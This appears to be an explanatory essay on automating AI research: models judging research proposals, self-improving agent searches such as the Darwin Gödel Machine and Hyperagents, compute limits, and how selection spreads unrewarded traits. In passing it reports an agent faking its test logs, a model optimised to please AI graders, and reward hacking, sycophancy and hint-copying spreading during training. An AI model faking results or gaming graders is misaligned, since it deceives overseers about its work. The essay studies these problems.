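AI developers could save a lot of computing time if a language model could pick out good research ideas before anyone tried them. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE* with proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. A model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

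Experts also found it hard to choose between proposals. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% among judgments that researchers called strongly confident. The final test has 92 pairs in which one strongly confident researcher scored the proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would agree with these labels 77% of the time.

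The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs. The others ranged down to about 41%, and none was clearly different from chance. Even the 60% needs some caution. For a model that guesses on 92 pairs, the standard deviation of the score is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points

The highest of 19 independent guessers would on average score about 1.84 standard deviations above 50%, which is also about 60%. So the top score alone is no evidence that any of the models can judge research. Better evidence is that Fable 5 improved when it could reason for longer, from 48% to 60% on pairs and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time.

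The models' mistakes were partly systematic. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved accuracy by 17 points in a test of only 18 pairs. A search that used such a model as its evaluator would tend to select proposals that repeat the question's wording.

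Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. If that is right, using one model to judge another's ideas could be particularly risky, because the model proposing ideas may be better at pleasing the judge than the judge is at recognising good ideas.

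A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had much chance to do well, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. The ten-minute figure matches the published schedule, which gave researchers 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in pairs for every 15 proposals. A more basic limitation is that nobody carried out the proposals, so the labels show which ideas researchers liked, and a model that agreed with every label might still be poor at picking ideas that work.

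*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead uses later publications as its standard. Language-model agents read the research literature in four areas up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the benchmark compared with research published in those areas in 2026. The proposals fell well short of matching the published research. The agents were better at finding the general directions that researchers were pursuing than at turning them into the specific approaches that followed. This standard is also imperfect, because a good idea may be one that nobody else has published.

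In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), 14 models chose between ways to proceed in long projects. On average, they chose correctly about 51% of the time on both kinds of research choice, and 58% and 36% of the time on two kinds of engineering choice. The 36% is worse than guessing, so a developer would have done better on those choices by doing the opposite of what the models recommended.

These tests use different standards, but models did poorly on all of them. For now, a model's opinion might help discard obviously bad ideas, but it looks much too unreliable to choose among plausible ones. Models do better when they can run the ideas and get a numerical score. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that such tasks are suitable to hand to AI even if nobody fully trusts it, because anyone can check the result. People would still have to decide which scores are worth improving.

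### When small training runs pick the wrong method

Even when developers can test an idea, they may only be able to do so at a much smaller scale than its intended use. Training a large model can take thousands of chips for months, so researchers usually compare new methods on small models first. They use these small runs to predict how the methods will rank on large models, and the predicted ranking can be wrong, as happened in the search that found Lion.

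One reason is that methods improve at different rates as models grow. Take two imaginary training methods, and let *C* be the computation in a training run, measured in multiples of a small test. Suppose the avoidable part of each method's error is:

Method A: 1.00 / *C*^0.10

Method B: 1.10 / *C*^0.12

| Computation | Error with A | Error with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
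| 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

A search that tested only at the smallest size would discard B, which is the better method for any run more than about 117 times as large. Small tests can also mislead when a method helps a small model mainly by making up for its limited capacity, because a large model doesn't need that help. And the best settings can change with size, so a comparison at one setting may be unfair to one of the methods.

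Testing both methods at two sizes would help. If B's error is 10% higher than A's in the smallest run but only 5% higher in a run ten times as large, B might overtake A at larger sizes. This is an explaining test, since it shows how each method's error changes with size. But random variation between runs could easily hide a difference of a few per cent, and a trend over two small sizes may not continue to runs a thousand times larger.

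Small runs still give a lot of improvement for the compute they use. Suppose scores in small runs have a correlation of 0.5 with scores at full size, and both follow a bell curve. Picking the best of 100 methods by their small runs then gives, on average, half the improvement of testing all 100 at full size, or about as much as testing six at full size. If each small run uses 1/10,000 as much compute as a large one, all 100 together use 1% of the compute of a single large run. This assumes that the correlation holds for the highest scorers, but selection tends to pick out methods that suit small models unusually well.

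Some improvements do carry over to larger models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models, including deception and flattering the user. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had used. This is good evidence for a modest increase in size, but the increase for Lion was far larger. frmsaul considers some questions hard to quantify at all, including whether a safety technique will keep working on more capable models.

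The decisive test of a training method is to use it in a full-size run and then test the resulting model. For many abilities, such as programming and mathematics, all of this can happen inside a data centre, so AI developers, unlike protein designers, don't need a laboratory. But full-size runs are expensive. A developer who can afford ten of them and keeps only the best one gets at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information from that choice. Blind search needs far more than ten trials, so most of them have to use small models, whose scores are the least certain to apply to full-size ones.

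## Whether selected improvements make the next search better

Most of the searches described so far improve a product, such as a packing rule or an optimizer, but leave the search unchanged. AlphaEvolve could find many better packings without getting better at finding the next one. For a system to improve itself, some of the improvements it finds must improve how it searches.

### A test for compounding

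Call everything that turns one version into the next the improver. It includes the proposer, its instructions and tools, and the rule for choosing which candidates to build on. Someone who wants to know whether a search has made its improver better could do this:

1. Take the improver as it was before the search and as it is afterwards.
2. Give both the same starting candidate, on a task that neither has worked on.
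3. Give both the same evaluator and the same budget.
4. Compare how much each one raises the score.

Passing this test once doesn't mean that progress will speed up. Suppose the first round makes the improver 10% better, and each later round brings *r* times the gain of the round before. If *r* is below 1, the gains add up to roughly:

10% × (1 + *r* + *r*² + ...) = 10% / (1 − *r*)

If *r* is one half, the improver gets about 20% better and then practically stops improving. The gains add up without limit only if *r* is at least 1, so a system with a lower *r* can improve itself, but only up to a limit.

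### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, an imaginary program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove such things about a real AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their candidates are coding agents, each made of Python code that gives a language model tools and instructions. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one that could only view or overwrite whole files. The search then repeated these steps 80 times:

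1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. The archive keeps the child if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

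In step 1, the chance of picking an agent that solves a share *a* of its tasks and has *n* working children is proportional to:

1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

An agent that solves half its tasks starts out about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves a fifth. Once it has nine working children, it is about as likely to be picked as a childless agent that solves a fifth.

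The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. The agents had added finer editing tools and a way to attempt a problem several times and choose the best answer. These changes also helped with a language model not used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. As in Avida, some of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents.

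Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part removed or changed. The Polyglot figures come from a subset of 50 tasks on which the first agent scored 14%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The top scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

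The second row comes close to the compounding test. The full system gained 30 points on SWE-bench, and a version whose improver never changed gained 19, so letting the improver change added 11. Agents in the full system also broke less often: 51.3% of children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent wrote every change. But the full run cost about $22,000 and the other about $10,000, so part of the difference may come from spending more. The full system's result was fairly stable over three runs on Polyglot, but there was no such check on SWE-bench.

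The last row shows that harmful changes can compound too. Without an archive, an agent that damages its own ability to edit code has to make the next change with the damaged version. The search made almost no progress under this condition.

In all these runs, the agents could not change the language model's weights, the benchmark, the rules of the archive, or the instructions for diagnosing failures. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* that fixed loops like these, designed by people, will not keep up as self-improving agents in general become more capable, and that agents need to judge and adapt their own ways of learning.

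The Darwin Gödel Machine also assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is better at modifying itself. This is plausible because self-modification is a coding task, but the match isn't perfect (one agent faked its test logs). *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well all of its descendants perform. This is a more direct measure of whether an agent leads to better agents, but it takes longer because the descendants must be created first. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) changes how agents decide what to edit. It compares several agents' attempts at the same task to find out which habits help, so its tests partly serve to explain why some agents do better.

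### Hyperagents and the clearest result so far

Getting better at a task makes an agent better at changing its own code only if the two need similar skills. An agent selected for writing poetry would probably be no better at editing Python. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) addressed this by letting the improver evolve too. Their program contains a task agent, which does the task, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself.

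They first ran it on two tasks together. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and the other was to write scoring rules that would teach a simulated robot to move. Then they took the evolved meta agents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They stopped the meta agents from changing any further and gave each one 50 attempts to produce a better task agent. These are the median gains in grading accuracy over five runs:

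| Carried over from the earlier runs | Gain after 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| The task agent only | 0.10 |
| The meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

This is almost the compounding test above, and the evolved improvers pass it. They had learned to log earlier versions' scores and keep notes on what had gone wrong. In one note, an improver wrote that the latest version accepted 94% of papers because the previous change had overcorrected, and proposed stricter criteria for the next version.

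The size of the gain is misleading, though. The original task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, not because the underlying language model couldn't grade mathematics. Some of the 0.63 comes from fixing the format, which the original meta agent usually failed to do in 50 attempts.

The advantage also shrank when the search ran longer. After 200 attempts, with the meta agents free to keep changing, the programs that began with evolved meta agents reached 0.64 and those that began from nothing reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. An *r* below 1 would produce this pattern, but so would a task on which further progress is hard from any starting point. Even a grading program built by experts scored only 0.67. On Polyglot, making the meta agent editable brought no clear advantage over the Darwin Gödel Machine.

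In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues did not change the language model, the tasks, the evaluator or the rule for picking parents. They say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Searches that change their own strategy

Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, evolve the search strategy during a run. The strategy decides which earlier programs the language model sees and whether to ask it for a small refinement or a new structure. When progress stalls, another language model writes a new strategy based on how the previous ones did. EvoX rates each strategy by:

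(*s*₂ − *s*₁) × log(1 + *s*₁) / √*W*

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the best scores before and after the strategy was used, and *W* is the number of programs tried in between. The formula rewards progress, and rewards it more when the starting score is already high. Selection therefore acts on the search's ability to find gains, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine relied on the assumption that this ability went along with high scores.

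One task was to write a program that removes noise from a changing signal. A search that always chose earlier programs at random raised its score from 0.499 to 0.530 and then stalled. EvoX began the same way, but at step 40 it switched to combining programs with different strengths, such as a smooth output or a short delay. Its score then made the largest jump of the run, and it finished 34.1% above the unchanging search. On a geometric problem, Liu and colleagues started from four different strategies, and in each case the search did better when EvoX could replace the strategy than when the strategy stayed fixed.

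So an improved strategy can help the rest of the same run. But EvoX normally goes back to random choice at the start of each new problem, and the model that writes the strategies never changes, so strategies improved on one problem don't help with the next.

*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave one agent control over much more. During a run, the agent could rewrite its rules for choosing parents and survivors, its diagnostic tools, its memory and how it directed other agents. On ten programming-contest problems, with the same language model and up to 100 programs per problem, Organon averaged 2,479 on held-out cases, compared with 2,056 for EvoX. It did worse than EvoX on two geometric problems.

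Organon also corrected some of its own mistakes. On one contest problem, it had written a survival rule backwards, so it was keeping the five weakest programs. Fixing the rule brought back a discarded program, and the final winner descended from that program.

Ahmed and colleagues report that on 14 of 21 problems, at least 70% of the improvement came after the agent first revised itself. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the revisions helped, because the first one typically came after only four of a possible 100 attempts, so almost all of the search came afterwards whether or not the revisions were useful. A better test would compare the agent with an otherwise identical one that couldn't revise itself, but Ahmed and colleagues leave that kind of experiment to future work.

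Some of Organon's advantage may come from designed experiments. In one run, the agent investigated eight failed programs and traced seven of the failures to an indented import line. The rival systems received scores and feedback but couldn't build new diagnostic tools. As with the bin-packing agents, finding out why programs fail may have mattered more than changing how the search selects them.

### One change that the system rejected

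*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent with a stricter rule for accepting changes to itself. The agent worked on 14 problems in six days of October 2026, at a model cost of about $180, and improved on published results for four open problems in quantum information. A separate loop could edit the agent's instructions, tools and notes, but a part of the program that the agent couldn't change had to approve each new version. That part compared the old and new versions on the tasks used to develop the change and on held-out tasks, and it rejected any new version that cost more than 1.5 times as much to run as the old one.

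Only one self-written change reached this check. The system had drawn four lessons from its earlier runs, including not to repeat searches that had already failed. Its score on the held-out tasks was already perfect. With these lessons, its score on the development tasks rose from 0.927 to 0.944, but the new version cost 2.02 times as much to run, so the system rejected it.

The original version therefore made every discovery, and Ganesan says there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems. Ganesan made several of the most useful changes by hand. After some agents returned the starting solution without searching, Ganesan rewrote the strategies for mathematics problems, and the next session produced one of the four quantum results.

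The rejected change shows why the compounding test has to compare improvers on equal budgets. An improver that gains slightly more but uses twice the budget may be worse than running the old one twice.

### Gains that reach AI development

All of these systems leave the language model unchanged, although their results depend mostly on it. A loop that included the model's own training could have a much larger effect. AlphaEvolve already does this on a small scale. Novikov and colleagues report that it made one operation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It also found a better way of assigning jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve can then use later Gemini models.

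The loop is still weak. Making an operation 23% faster cuts its running time by about 19%, so if that saved 1% of total training time, the operation must have taken up about 5% of it. Even making the operation infinitely fast would save only that 5%. A 1% saving lets Google train slightly more for the same money, but it doesn't make Gemini any better at proposing programs. Each turn of the loop also takes months, according to Novikov and colleagues.

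In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) searched for changes that could affect a model's abilities more directly. They gave a language model about 150 notes drawn from 100 research papers and asked it for designs that needed less computation for attention, the operation that AVO had sped up on NVIDIA's chips. Over 1,773 rounds, the system trained small models with its designs and tested the promising designs in larger models. After each test, another component read the full results and wrote down lessons for the next round. In models with about 340 million weights, 105 designs beat DeltaNet, a design by human researchers.

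Xu and colleagues then tested five of the 105 in models with 1.3 billion weights. The best averaged 52.0% over 16 benchmarks, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet, and the weakest beat DeltaNet by less than a tenth of a point. The same system also searched for new reinforcement learning methods. Ten of the methods it found beat GRPO on a model with 4 billion weights, but only three gave significant gains in every subject area tested on a model with 14 billion weights. Both searches again show that much of a gain can disappear in a larger model.

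They also classified where the architecture designs came from. The last column follows from their percentages:

| Main source of the design | Share of all designs | Share of the 105 successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human research papers | 51.7% | 48.6% | about 5.6% |
| The system's own earlier trials | 38.2% | 44.8% | about 6.9% |
| New ideas | 10.1% | 6.6% | about 3.9% |

Designs based on the system's own trials succeeded slightly more often than those based on human papers, as one would expect if earlier results were improving later designs. But the differences are small enough to be due to chance. None of the new designs went into the language model that proposed them, so the search improved parts for future AI systems but not the model itself.

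The automated alignment researchers of Chen, Wen and Kirchner found methods for reducing unwanted behaviour in small models, and the best of these beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is a strong result on problems with a clear score, but an agent can achieve it without inventing anything, by trying many known methods and combining the ones that work. The submissions in TasteVal contained no major new components, and few of ASI-Evolve's successful designs came from new ideas, so the alignment methods are probably not much more original.

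Gains from reusing known methods are just as useful, but they may run out sooner. A search that mostly recombines published ideas could slow down once it has tried the best combinations, unless its own results supply new ideas. The alignment methods also fail the compounding test, because they changed the small models under study, not the agents doing the research.

### What a success rate on research tasks can show

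Another possible sign of compounding is a rise in how often agents complete ordinary research tasks without help. Suppose the rate at an AI company doubles from 25% to 50%.

Doubling the success rate matters more for long projects than for single tasks. If a project requires three tasks in a row to succeed, each with the same independent chance, the probability of completing it rises from about 2% to about 13%. That would make it much easier to run a loop without people repairing it, though 13% is still low.

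A success rate doesn't show whether an agent used selection or planned research. An agent might complete a task by trying versions of a program until one passes, or by measuring what is wrong and fixing it, and both would count as one success. If people choose the tasks, much of the planning may also happen before the agents start. The higher rate would suggest that AI could do more of the labour in AI research, but it wouldn't show whether agents could choose a productive series of tasks by themselves.

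It also wouldn't show how much of the rise came from the agents' own earlier work. The agents might have helped build the models that replaced them, which would be compounding. But human researchers, more computing power or a change in the mix of tasks could also explain the rise.

### Whether computing power would limit the loop

If AI agents took over the thinking in AI research, they would still need chips to test their ideas. If waiting for training runs takes up a third of a project's time, the project can go at most three times as fast, however fast the agents think. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to produce 80 agents even though it trained no models, and a search over full-size training runs would be far more expensive.

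Others reply that the number of tests needed for a discovery isn't fixed. Better researchers choose more informative experiments, stop hopeless runs early and learn more from small models. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation as the best human experts to reach the same scores. More efficient training methods also help later searches, because a discovery that halves the computation needed to train a model lets the same chips run twice as many experiments.

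Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. In a standard model where researchers and chips start out equally important, an unlimited supply of researchers with a fixed supply of chips can speed up progress by at most:

2^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

| Elasticity | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
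| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Small differences in *σ* matter a lot, but there is too little data to settle its value. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from the spending of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Their first model gave about 2.6, which implies no limit from compute. For their second, they assumed that research depends on experiments close in size to the largest current models, and the estimate fell to about zero, which would make extra researchers useless without more chips.

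Tom Davidson (2025), a researcher at the think tank Forethought, gives a historical reason to doubt the second model. The largest training runs have grown faster than the companies' total computing power, so each company can now run fewer experiments near full size. If progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it has. This is a good argument against a very low elasticity, but it's weaker evidence about a future in which the number of researchers grows a thousandfold while the supply of chips stays the same, because nothing like that has happened before.

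A shortage of computing power seems more likely to slow such a loop than to prevent it from starting. It would slow blind selection most, because a blind search gets little more from each full-size test than which candidate won. The main ways to manage with fewer tests all involve choosing tests for the information they can provide, which a blind search does not do.

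## Which unrewarded traits selection carries along

Selecting for a high score can change traits that nobody scored. If a language model's longer answers are correct more often, a developer who keeps only the correct answers will also keep longer ones on average. The same could happen to traits that matter more than length, such as whether a model tells users what they want to hear.

### The Price equation

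Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and some trait appears in 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the incorrect ones, so 50% overall. If a developer discards the incorrect answers without looking at the trait, it will appear in 60% of the remaining answers.

George Price, a former chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory, published a general equation for changes like this in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it in a few lines. Let *q* be a candidate's share of the population before selection and *q*′ the share that its copies have afterwards. Its fitness is *w* = *q*′ / *q*, which averages 1 because both sets of shares add up to 1. Let *z* be the candidate's value for the trait and *z* + Δ*z* the value for its copies. Then:

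change in the average trait = average of *w*(*z* + Δ*z*) − average of *z*

= (average of *wz* − average of *z*) + average of *w*Δ*z*

= Cov(*w*, *z*) + average of *w*Δ*z*

The first term, which Gardner calls the selection term, is the covariance between fitness and the trait. It is positive when candidates with more of the trait leave more copies. The second, the transmission term, covers any difference between candidates and their copies.

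In the example, *w* is 2 for correct answers, because their share doubles from half to all, and 0 for incorrect ones. The average of *wz* is 0.5 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.6, and subtracting the original average of *z*, 0.5, leaves 0.1. The answers don't change, so the transmission term is zero and the trait rises by 10 percentage points.

For a trait that a candidate either has or lacks, the selection term has a simpler form. If a share *p* of the candidates have the trait, it is:

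*p* × (1 − *p*) × (average *w* with the trait − average *w* without it)

Here that is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.2 − 0.8) = 0.1 again. Selection has the most effect on a trait that about half the candidates have, and no effect on one that none have.

Selection can carry a trait along even if the trait doesn't help. The covariance would be the same whether the trait made answers correct, tended to accompany something else that did, or was linked to correct answers only by chance in a small sample.

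The Price equation follows from the definitions alone, so it is always true but predicts nothing without further assumptions. Some critics have compared it to the footballers' joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know this. He values the equation mainly as a definition of selection that applies to anything, living or not. Steven Frank's *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) uses the equation to describe natural selection and many learning algorithms in the same terms.

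### Belyaev's foxes

The most famous biological example is an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959 with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*, explains that the breeders selected only for tameness. An experimenter tested each pup monthly until it was six or seven months old by offering it food while trying to stroke it. In later years, no more than about 5% of males and 20% of females got to breed. Nobody trained the foxes. By the tenth generation, 18% of pups whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do, and after 30 to 35 generations 70% to 80% did.

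Other traits changed too. White patches appeared on some coats in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and curled tails. After 12 generations, the foxes' stress hormones had fallen to slightly more than half the level in a control group, and by about the 30th generation they had halved again. Belyaev thought that the genes controlling behaviour also help control how an animal's body develops, so that selecting for tameness would change both.

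This story is weaker than its fame suggests. In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) trace the foxes back to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada. Breeders there had selected for white markings long before Belyaev's experiment, and the island's foxes were already unusually friendly and occasionally had floppy ears. Lord and colleagues also collected figures on how common the traits became in Russia:

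| Trait | Foxes selected for tameness | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The floppy ears described in most accounts of the fox experiment were very rare, and hardly more common in the selected foxes than in the others. White patches and curled tails did become more common, but Lord and colleagues found no published data on whether the tamer foxes within the selected population were more likely to have them. That figure is close to the one needed to apply the Price equation. If foxes with white patches were no tamer than the rest, we would not expect selection for tameness to spread the patches. They could still have spread by chance, because few foxes bred in each generation and some of the tamest might have happened to have patches.

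If *w* is the number of offspring each fox actually had, luck counts as selection in the equation. Gardner excludes luck by using each fox's expected number of offspring instead, but nobody can observe that number directly. So although the equation holds exactly for Belyaev's foxes, we can't use it to determine why their coats changed.

Later work has answered some of the criticism. A genetic study described by the Institute for Genomic Biology found that the Russian foxes were among the most genetically diverse captive populations, which makes large accidental changes somewhat less likely. *Defining the domestication syndrome*, a reply to Lord and colleagues, argues that their criteria are too strict and that domestic animals share a small core of traits, but agrees that there is little evidence that the same genes cause all of them. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness,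 explains the domestication syndrome* proposes disrupted reproduction as the cause instead. The fall in stress hormones is probably the best example of a change that came with tameness, though low stress may be part of what makes a fox tame.

### A model that learned to follow hints

Experiments on AI can measure the covariance that is missing for the foxes. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) applied the Price equation to reinforcement learning in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. Reinforcement learning changes how likely the model is to give an answer rather than copying the answer, so they define *w* as the answer's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. An answer that agrees with the user still does so after the update, so the transmission term is zero for traits of this kind.

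Soubki and colleagues trained a model with 0.5 billion weights on four-option arithmetic questions, such as (36 + 22) × 6. Prompts included a hint, for example that another person had suggested option D, though some models were trained without hints. The model was rewarded only for the correct answer, whatever the hint was. They varied how often the hints were right during training, from 10% to 90%. They ran each version three times, with 100 updates per run and 128 answers per update.

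The test used 512 other questions, each with two different wrong hints. The score is how much more often a model picked a wrong option when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested the other wrong option. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

When the training hints were right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong hint. When the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or there were no hints, the effect of changing the hint was close to zero at the end of training. The sum of the covariances over all 100 updates matched the measured change to within 0.033 on the same scale.

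Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so hints that were right 25% of the time contained no information. With hints that are right half the time, a model that can't do the arithmetic doubles its score by copying. With hints that are right 10% of the time, it could raise its score by avoiding the suggested option, but only from 25% to 30%, which may be too little for it to learn in 100 updates. A model that already solved 95% of the problems would lower its score by copying even the best hints. The result probably depends on how weak the model was at arithmetic, and larger models might learn something different from the same hints.

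Soubki and colleagues use the term "hitchhiker" for any trait that spreads this way without being an explicit target of the reward. They distinguish hitchhiking from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the reward. The difference is small in this experiment. The evaluator had no flaw and graded every answer accurately, but a model could still earn rewards by copying a hint instead of doing the arithmetic. Unlike a fox's white patches, copying was useful during training, and it became harmful only when the hints were wrong.

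Soubki and colleagues' simulation is a purer case of hitchhiking. It has 512 questions with 16 possible answers each, and a hidden quality determines how often each answer earns a reward. They gave some answers an extra trait that correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. So a trait can spread because it earns rewards or because it accompanies something that does, and the covariance doesn't show which. The same applies to reward-seeking, the habit of working out what will score well. A framework called Trait Selection Decomposition is meant to explain how that habit spreads.

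### Traits inside the network

Soubki and colleagues also tracked traits that users can't see in a model's answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Before training a model with 2 billion weights on school maths problems, they measured how strongly each feature correlated with correct answers. They then followed 15 features: the five with the most positive correlations, the five with the most negative, and five with almost no correlation.

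The transmission term complicates the analysis here because training can change how the network represents a concept, so the same answer might activate a feature more or less strongly than before. Soubki and colleagues avoided this by measuring the features about halfway through the network and training only the later layers. This made the experiment cleaner, but developers would rarely want to freeze half of a model they were trying to improve.

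Over 20 updates, features that started with positive correlations generally became more active and those with negative correlations less active. Most of this happened in the first three to five updates, although the model's accuracy on training problems kept improving after that. The change calculated from the Price equation had a correlation of 0.98 with the observed change from one update to the next, with a slope of 1.02.

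The equation is true by definition, so the 0.98 mainly confirms that Soubki and colleagues sampled enough answers to estimate it well. They say the equation accounts for changes but does not forecast them, and nobody can calculate *w* for an update until the update has happened. The direction in which the features moved is more informative, because Soubki and colleagues measured the correlations before training began.

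They recommend checking for unwanted traits throughout training, not just at the end. If one is spreading, a developer could subtract a penalty for it:

new reward = task reward − *λ* × amount of the unwanted trait

The number *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The penalty makes the trait part of the score, so any mistakes in how the developer measures the trait become faults in the evaluator. For instance, a model penalised for agreeing with users might learn to agree in words that the measurement misses.

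### Forecasting which behaviours will spread

Forecasting a change requires assuming how selection will act in future updates. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this with an equation borrowed from population genetics. The company developed Beam, a language model with about 500 billion weights that anyone can download, and trained it on examples of good answers before reinforcement learning. It found that the model's behaviours after this first stage gave some indication of its final behaviour, but reinforcement learning could make them much more or less common.

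Suppose a behaviour appears in a share *π* of answers, and that these answers score *g* standard deviations higher than other answers to the same questions. They are then (1 − *π*)*g* above the average, and the others are *πg* below it. Each group of answers affects the model in proportion to its size multiplied by its distance from the average. Training therefore strengthens the behaviour by an amount proportional to *π*(1 − *π*)*g* and weakens the alternatives by the same amount. The two effects add up to:

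change in log-odds per update ≈ 2*k* × *g* × *π* × (1 − *π*)

The log-odds are ln(*π* / (1 − *π*)), and *k* is a constant for the training recipe. Reflection AI estimated *k* from one completed run and reused it for others. It measured *π* and *g* before reinforcement learning began, using a few dozen groups of scored answers. The formula is a form of replicator equation, which biologists use to model how competing types spread. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* derived similar equations in 2002 for reinforcement learning agents that play games against each other.

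Like the selection term in the Price equation, this formula contains the share with the trait multiplied by the share without it. It adds the assumption that *g* stays roughly constant, so a developer can apply it repeatedly to estimate how common a behaviour will become.

If the assumption holds, rare behaviours spread very slowly at first. Solving the equation gives the time each behaviour takes to reach half of all answers, for the same *g*:

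| Share of answers at the start | Time to reach 50%, compared with starting at 10% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 |
| 1% | about 8 times as long |
| 0.1% | about 76 times as long |

When a gene has a steady advantage in nature, its odds grow by the same factor every generation, so it takes only about twice as long to reach 50% from 1% as from 10%. Rarity slows growth more in this model of reinforcement learning because each update strengthens a behaviour only in proportion to how often it appears. By the same calculation, a penalised behaviour would take about seven times as long to fall from 10% to 1% as from 50% to 10%, so training could make the behaviour uncommon long before eliminating it.

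Reflection AI tested two kinds of forecast. The first was for the reward itself, which should rise in proportion to how much scores vary among answers to the same question. Across 318 training runs, the forecast gains correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains. A simpler forecast, based only on the model's best result from several attempts, correlated at 0.46. Squaring these correlations shows that the two forecasts explain about 62% and 21% of the variation in actual gains.

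With the same value of *k*, the equation also correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would spread or shrink under different reward functions. Reflection AI used these forecasts to design filters and changes to the reward that reduced unnecessary formatting and answers that followed a rigid template. Forecasts of misbehaviour are closer to what a safety researcher would want than forecasts of reward, but the evidence for them is thinner, because the 318 runs test the reward forecasts and Reflection AI gives no comparable success rate for the behaviour forecasts.

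Behaviours can also spread from one kind of task to another. Some of Reflection AI's training tasks required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information. Afterwards the model began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The company added two graders to the reward for conversations, one penalising unnecessary content and the other penalising withholding an answer, and the questions became less frequent. A forecast based only on scores in ordinary conversations would probably have missed this, because the behaviour had been rewarded in other tasks.

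### When a search copies and rewrites programs

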